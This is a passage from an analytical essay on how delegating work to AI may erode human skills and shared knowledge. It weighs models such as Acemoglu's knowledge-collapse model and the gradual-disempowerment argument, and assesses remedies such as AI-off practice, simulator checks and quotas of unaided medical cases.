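Experts also add to what everyone else knows. Suppose a caseworker works out how the rules apply to a delivery driver whose income changes every day. She settles his claim and writes a note that helps her colleagues with the next driver. If an AI agent settles the claim instead, the driver may get an equally good decision, but nobody writes the note for her colleagues.

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this side effect. In their model, good decisions require *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms. Context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People who make an effort to learn about their own case also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. They ignore this contribution when deciding how much effort to make, because almost all of the benefit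 goes to others.

In the basic version, the AI supplies only context-specific advice. Its users are better off at first because they get a good answer with less effort. But less effort also produces less new general knowledge, and existing knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. As general knowledge shrinks, effort achieves less, so people put in even less.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4 per cent, better AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock recovers from any temporary loss. If effort falls by more than 4 per cent, there is a tipping point below which general knowledge falls to zero. Better AI raises that tipping point, and once the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level.

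Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that people are best off with AI of limited accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy that follows from the model, which is to pause agentic AI temporarily to rebuild public knowledge and then permanently cap its accuracy. That policy would be very hard to defend to a patient who got worse advice because of it. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in the model, and they harm nobody now. Professional standards help too, because a doctor who must complete years of training has to put in some effort, however good the AI is.

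The 4 per cent threshold comes from the model's equations, and Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured how much people cut back. People may also redirect their effort instead of reducing it. The caseworker might spend her free afternoon finding out why so many drivers apply, which could help her colleagues more than the note.

Kallel and El Louadi cite research which found that questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, compared with similar platforms that ChatGPT affected less. The decline could mean that programmers are sharing less knowledge, or that they are sharing it in private chats and company documents that researchers cannot see.

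The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also doubtful, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension of the model where AI generates some general knowledge by itself, the worst outcome is a low level of general knowledge rather than none. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who teach younger ones, and argues that including them would change its results about collapse. The model is a good reason to monitor whether people still share what they learn, but a poor basis for predicting that they will stop.

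### Losing influence through many small delegations

Societies could also lose control over how they are run. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence without any AI system trying to seize power. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated.

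If AI systems do most of the work, that reason weakens. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply may lose its customers, and a state that does so may fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to delegate even if it would prefer that nobody did. Losses in one area can make losses in another harder to resist. For example, companies that earn most of the income can pay for more lobbying, and voters who get their news and advice from AI systems may find it harder to judge what those companies want. Each decision to delegate could be reasonable by itself and still contribute to a result that hardly anybody would have chosen.

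This argument may underestimate what people could do with AI that reliably follows their instructions. They could use it to notice the trend, understand new laws and organise against them. But an assistant that helps one firm or voter compete does not remove the pressure to compete. Removing that pressure would take agreements between firms or between states.

People can also keep political power after they stop working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on their working children. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Some of their governments need little from their citizens and give them little say, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Institutions that are strong before the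 change may therefore survive it.

The argument also has a more basic problem: it includes no rate or threshold, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The evidence on office workers and doctors cannot settle whether whole societies will lose influence. It seems sensible to be especially careful with delegations that would weaken elections, courts or officials' ability to refuse an order, but the argument is not a reason to keep people doing routine work such as copying figures from payslips.

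### Reasons to expect less harm

People have given up many skills to machines and hardly missed them. Few people can now multiply large numbers quickly on paper, and most would struggle to make their own clothes. Kallel and El Louadi note that people have long raised similar alarms about new technology weakening the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful.

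This record is encouraging, but AI may not follow the same pattern. A calculator is almost never wrong and does one narrow job, so its users rarely need the old skill and can learn another one. An AI system makes mistakes that somebody has to catch, and it may take over the work people would have moved on to.

Governments can also pay for training that employers would not provide. In the US, Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, helps hospitals pay to train new doctors. Since 2017, Britain has charged large employers a levy that they can recover by spending it on apprenticeships. Such schemes address the externality directly, but they may pay for training that employers would have provided anyway, and they cannot give a trainee practice if the AI system decides every claim.

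Some organisations have taken work back from machines. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, and admitted it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the roles. The reversal was easy because the bank changed its mind within weeks and the staff still knew how to do the work.

Toyota's reversal took more effort. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had replaced machines with people at about 100 workspaces in Japan, so that workers could relearn the craft and find ways to improve the production lines. At one plant, workers forged crankshafts by hand. By Toyota's own account, what they learned helped it cut crankshaft production waste by 10 per cent and shorten the production line. The company kept using robots for most of its production.

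The US Naval Academy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, years after dropping the subject, partly because of fears that an attacker could disable satellite navigation. The academy could do this because other people still had the skill, and Toyota had veterans who remembered working by hand. Heydari points out that an organisation can give a task back to people at once, but this does not immediately restore their skill. If nobody is left who can teach the work, the organisation may have to rediscover how to do it from books and old records.

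## Which skills should be kept, and how?

Toyota and the US Naval Academy could revive old skills because some people still had them. But practice takes time, and no organisation can keep everyone good at everything that machines now do, so it has to choose. A skill is worth keeping if at least one of these is true:

- People need it to take over when the system fails.
- People need it to judge the system's output.
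- People need it to teach others or advance the field.
- Exercising it is valuable in itself.

Interpreted broadly, this test would preserve almost every skill, because someone may still need even a rare one such as shoeing horses. The test is more useful if the organisation also asks how many people need the skill, how good they have to be, and how quickly they would have to use it.

### Long division, hand-flying, scans and moral judgement

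Hardly anyone needs long division as a backup for a calculator, because another calculator is usually within reach. Checking a calculator's answer takes only a rough estimate. Someone who divides 4,812 by 12 and gets 40.1 has probably mistyped a number, and she can tell because the answer should be about 400. Maths teachers need long division and a few people enjoy it, but most adults can let it go if they can still estimate roughly how large an answer should be.

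Hand-flying is worth keeping, if only because pilots may have just seconds to respond when an autopilot disconnects, and nobody else on board can do it for them. Every airline pilot therefore needs the skill, including the ability to keep track of the aircraft's position mentally. The pilots in Casner's simulator had more trouble with this than with the controls.

The case for keeping the skill of reading scans is more complicated. Radiologists may need it when the software fails, since a hospital can often delay a routine scan or send it elsewhere but can't do that with a suspected stroke at night. A stronger reason is that radiologists need the skill to judge the AI's output, because checking what it found largely means reading the scan again. If the software ever became so accurate that radiologists' corrections did more harm than good, most would no longer need the skill for checking.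 Some would still need it to teach and to interpret diseases missing from the software's training data.

A skill can also become less useful without fading. Germenis (2026) argues in *Ontological deskilling* that this is happening in precision medicine, which regroups patients by features such as molecular markers and predicted risk. A doctor may recognise the old disease categories as well as ever but find that they are no longer enough to decide what to do. A hospital should therefore repeat the test as the work changes.

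Moral judgement is the hardest case. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues roughly as follows:

1. Acting well takes practical skills, such as noticing that someone is suffering or that a rule doesn't fit the case.
2. People acquire these skills by practising them in real situations, as Aristotle thought.
3. Machines that take over those situations take away the practice.
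4. People may therefore lose moral skills or never acquire them, and without them they cannot develop good character.

Vallor's examples include autonomous weapons and robots that care for the elderly. She also thought that technology could improve moral skills if people designed and used it well.

It is unclear how much practice people would lose. A caseworker who applies a fixed formula to forty claims a day exercises little moral judgement. If software does the arithmetic and she spends the time saved with families facing eviction, she may exercise more. Vallor offered a philosophical argument rather than measurements. A test of unaided moral judgement would be hard to design because people disagree about the right answers.

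Even so, moral judgement seems the most worth keeping of the four, because every reason on the list applies to it. Many people also need it. An office can call in a specialist to value a business, but a caseworker who receives a wrongful order has to recognise for herself that it is wrongful.

### How far does the calculator comparison go?

People who worry that AI will erode skills often hear that teachers once worried about calculators. This reply has some merit, because researchers tested calculators and mostly found little harm. In 1986 Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies of school pupils and found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that pupils'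 skills improved when they could use calculators in tests as well as in lessons. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but there was no sign that using them had hindered pupils.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a lot of weight to history of this kind. It describes the field evidence that AI leaves people less capable on their own as one contested colonoscopy study, a parallel with aviation, and some small or correlational findings. It contrasts this evidence with a large body of contrary meta-analyses of earlier technologies. Those meta-analyses are a reasonable starting point, but they help only if AI resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that matter.

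AI is much like a calculator when it does a step that the user has chosen and can check. A pupil with a calculator still has to read the problem, decide to divide, and type in the right numbers. A caseworker who asks a system to add up four payslips is in a similar position. But if she hands over the whole claim, the system also decides which payslips count and which rule applies. Calculator users still practise making such decisions, and a calculator is also far less likely than an AI system to be wrong.

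The calculator studies suggest that it matters how people introduce a tool. Calculators did little harm alongside ordinary teaching, and the only sign of harm was among children who were still learning arithmetic. That fits the trial in Turkey, where a guided tutor avoided the learning loss that an open chatbot caused.

### Measures that might preserve skill

Aviation regulators already require some of the measures that people propose for AI, but the evidence that they preserve skill is thin.

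| Measure | Does anyone require it? | Has anyone tested whether it keeps people skilled? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | No, though some firms do it | No good test so far |
| Flying by hand on ordinary flights | No, but the US regulator recommends it | Only indirectly |
| An AI curriculum for endoscopists | No, a professional society recommends it | No good test so far |
| Simulator practice of rare failures | Yes, for US airline pilots | Yes, with mixed results |
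| A first attempt before AI help | No, though some firms do it | Partly, in experiments on learning |
| Sending some tasks to people to keep them in practice | No, it is a proposal | Only in early research |
| Tests of unaided performance | Yes, for airline pilots | They reveal a loss but don't prevent it |
| A reserve of specialists | No, it is a proposal | No good test so far |

**Scheduled work without AI.** The obvious remedy for lost practice is more practice. For this reason, *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers deskilling the most straightforward kind of skill damage to treat, at least in principle. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026)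 proposes alternating periods of aided and unaided work, with tasks getting harder over time. David Martin of Boston Consulting Group suggests a week without AI every quarter, according to The News' *Is AI deskilling you?*. None of these proposals comes with evidence of how much practice is enough.

Some firms already set aside time for work without AI. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) describes an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month, with case studies, design exercises and team discussions. An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day contest in which teams build prototypes without AI. These events may be good for morale, but a caseworker who spends Friday afternoon on a design exercise doesn't practise working out a hairdresser's income. The office would have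 to use the time for the tasks its staff would otherwise forget how to do.

**Manual flying and simulators.** In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert because an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. It was not binding, but since 2019 the FAA has required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to recover from stalls and to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. The crew of Air France flight 447 faced both problems.

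Simulator practice can teach people to handle a familiar exercise without teaching them the broader skill. In a 2013 experiment, Casner and two colleagues gave airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded well when the emergency came in the form they knew from training, but when it came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more. Simulator sessions should therefore vary the failure and give no warning of it. The benefits office could switch off its software one morning without notice and have caseworkers decide old claims whose outcomes it already knows.

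According to Pedersen and colleagues, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively. Teaching endoscopists how AI fails seems worthwhile, but whether they keep their skill at finding growths probably depends more on how many examinations they still do without AI.

At Shell, junior staff must frame the problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis before they use AI to refine it. Goel and his co-authors report better questions, clearer reasoning and faster progress towards independent work, but give no figures.

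*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) provides some indirect support. In the experiment, people solved logic puzzles with AI help available and later without it. They asked for help more often when asking carried a smaller penalty, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much they kept reasoning independently than to how often they asked. The paper suggests encouraging a first attempt, delaying help or giving partial hints.

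Such designs may prevent harm without making anyone more skilled. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that helps learners judge when to rely on an AI assistant. Learners who received the feedback asked the assistant for the answer less often. But on a later test without AI, they scored only about as well as people who had never had the assistant.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system that allocates work should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, purely to maintain their skills. They accept that this makes the work slightly less efficient. Trainees would get tasks at the edge of their ability. For example, a new caseworker who can assess applicants with one salary might next get an applicant with two part-time jobs, while someone else takes the applicant with two years of business accounts.

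*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) applies a similar idea to machines that share control with a person, as in performance driving. The machine steers people towards situations they can learn from, and the paper reports that this can help prevent skill loss while performance remains strong. To copy this, an office would need to know what each trainee can do alone, but a trainee who has had AI help with all her work may never have shown that.

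**Tests of unaided performance.** *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the most visible kind of skill damage, because people start to do worse in assessments they used to pass. But the decline is visible only if they take the assessments without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that practice histories, portfolios and even test results are now often partly the work of AI tools. The harm from lost practice may then stay hidden for years.

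Airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks that include some flying by hand. In British breast screening, the people who read mammograms work through sets of images with known answers. Other professions could introduce similar checks without waiting for better evidence about deskilling, since the results would supply that evidence.

### A quota of unaided cases

Suppose a hospital department has 20 specialists who handle 10,000 cases a year with AI, or 500 each. If it reserves 5 per cent of the cases for work without AI, each specialist gets 25 unaided cases a year, or roughly one a fortnight.

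No study gives a minimum number, so the department has to consider what the 25 cases would contain. For example, a specialist who finds growths in 30 per cent of colonoscopy patients will find them in seven or eight of the 25 patients she examines without AI each year. That might be enough to keep up the habit of searching. But among these cases she would meet a condition that affects one patient in 200 only about once every eight years, so the quota gives her almost no practice with rare conditions, where she may most need to notice that the AI is wrong.

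Twenty-five cases are also far too few to show whether she has lost skill. If she finds a growth in 7 of 25 patients, her true detection rate could be between about 12 and 49 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase to detect a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. At 25 a year, one specialist would take more than 27 years to do that many. Even 688 looks too low, because the usual formula for comparing two separate groups of patients gives about 1,370, which would take the whole department nearly three years of reserved cases.

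Recorded examinations would make a better test. In a set of 100 recordings, half with a growth, the specialist would see as many growths as she would find in more than six years of the quota. The department would also know which ones she had missed. If she found 40 of the 50, her true rate would probably be between 66 and 90 per cent. That is precise enough to reveal a serious loss of skill, though not a small one. But recordings cannot test how well she moves the camera.

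#### What the quota costs

If AI makes the work more accurate, the patients reserved for treatment without it get worse care. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this trade-off in how firms invest in their workers' skills. Keeping a worker involved when she performs below the AI's level lowers output now, but the practice builds her skill.

In the meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, specialists examining the 500 reserved patients without AI would miss adenomas in about 40 patients in whom they would have found one with AI. Most adenomas never become cancer, so far fewer than 40 people would be seriously harmed. The number of extra misses could also be close to zero. AI did not help the experienced endoscopists in Norway, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a randomised trial in everyday practice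 that also found no benefit.

Preparing for breakdowns probably doesn't justify a quota that leads to missed adenomas in 40 patients. If the software were down for 5 of the department's 250 working days, 200 patients would be affected. If the quota prevented a 6-point fall in unaided detection, the size of the fall in the Polish study, it would spare 12 of them a missed adenoma. The software would have to be down for about 17 days a year for the benefit to match the harm, and that much downtime would give the specialists more unaided practice than the quota does.

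The better argument for the quota is that practice may help specialists notice what the AI misses. If practice raised the detection rate among the 9,500 patients outside the quota by just over 0.4 percentage points, the department would find 40 more patients with adenomas and recover the whole loss. Nobody knows whether practice does this, and the department could not realistically measure such a small effect. It would have to use its judgement, and would have more reason to choose the quota if its specialists were already doing badly on the recordings.

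#### Should patients bear the cost?

The reserved patients accept a less accurate examination so that other patients can have more skilful doctors. Hospitals already ask something similar of patients treated by trainees, but a supervisor is usually there to correct the trainee's mistakes.

The department could protect its reserved patients in a similar way. A specialist who reads scans can record her own finding before switching on the AI, so she gets practice and the patient still benefits from the software. During a colonoscopy, a colleague could watch the AI's marks on a second screen and speak up before the examination ends. This takes the colleague's time, and the specialist may search less carefully if she knows that someone will catch what she misses. It still seems much fairer than leaving the AI off.

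Simulation poses no risk to patients, so if it maintains the same skill, it is hard to see how a hospital could justify practising on patients instead. But it may not maintain the same skill. A 2018 Cochrane review found that virtual-reality training helped beginners in endoscopy more than no training did, but there was too little evidence to tell whether it could replace early training on patients. Those trials involved trainees, so they provide even less evidence about whether simulation can maintain the skills of experienced specialists.

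The department could reasonably use recordings and simulators for testing and for rare conditions, and reserve patients for what these cannot reproduce. It should tell those patients and let them refuse. If it cannot arrange a second look with the AI, it should at least exclude patients at high risk of cancer.

#### Giving the cases to a few specialists

The department could instead give all 500 unaided cases to four specialists, who would do 125 each, or one every two working days. They would stay in much better practice than 20 people with 25 cases each. When the software failed, they could take the urgent patients while the other patients waited. Toyota's hand-forging lines were a similar arrangement.

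The drawback is that the other 16 specialists would keep approving AI-assisted work while their ability to judge it might decline. A reserve therefore suits skills that people need for teaching, or for breakdowns that can wait until a member of the reserve arrives. It would not help an airline unless a member was on every flight.

### How many organisations have a plan?

Few employers seem to have compared such options. The best-known recent figures come from BCG and IBM, which sell services that help companies adopt AI and reorganise their workforce, so both firms stand to gain if employers believe they have a problem.

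Half of the 70 senior executives BCG surveyed said they could already see deskilling in their organisations. But Goel and colleagues report that only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against it, and that a third had not explicitly discussed deskilling. One in ten is about seven companies, so even if BCG had picked the 70 at random, the true share could be from 4 to 20 per cent. The executives' answers were also impressions rather than test results.

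In a much larger study, IBM (2026) surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources and 8,800 employees between April and June. Sixty per cent of the employees worried about losing skills, and 46 per cent of the human resources heads named skill erosion among their top concerns.

The trade site People Matters reports that 80 per cent of organisations in the same study had a "reskilling roadmap" for AI. That is far higher than BCG's one in ten, but reskilling means teaching new skills, and staff can forget their old ones while they learn. Only 26 per cent of organisations had clearly defined which tasks people lead, which AI assists with and which AI carries out. The others would struggle to list the skills their employees have stopped practising.
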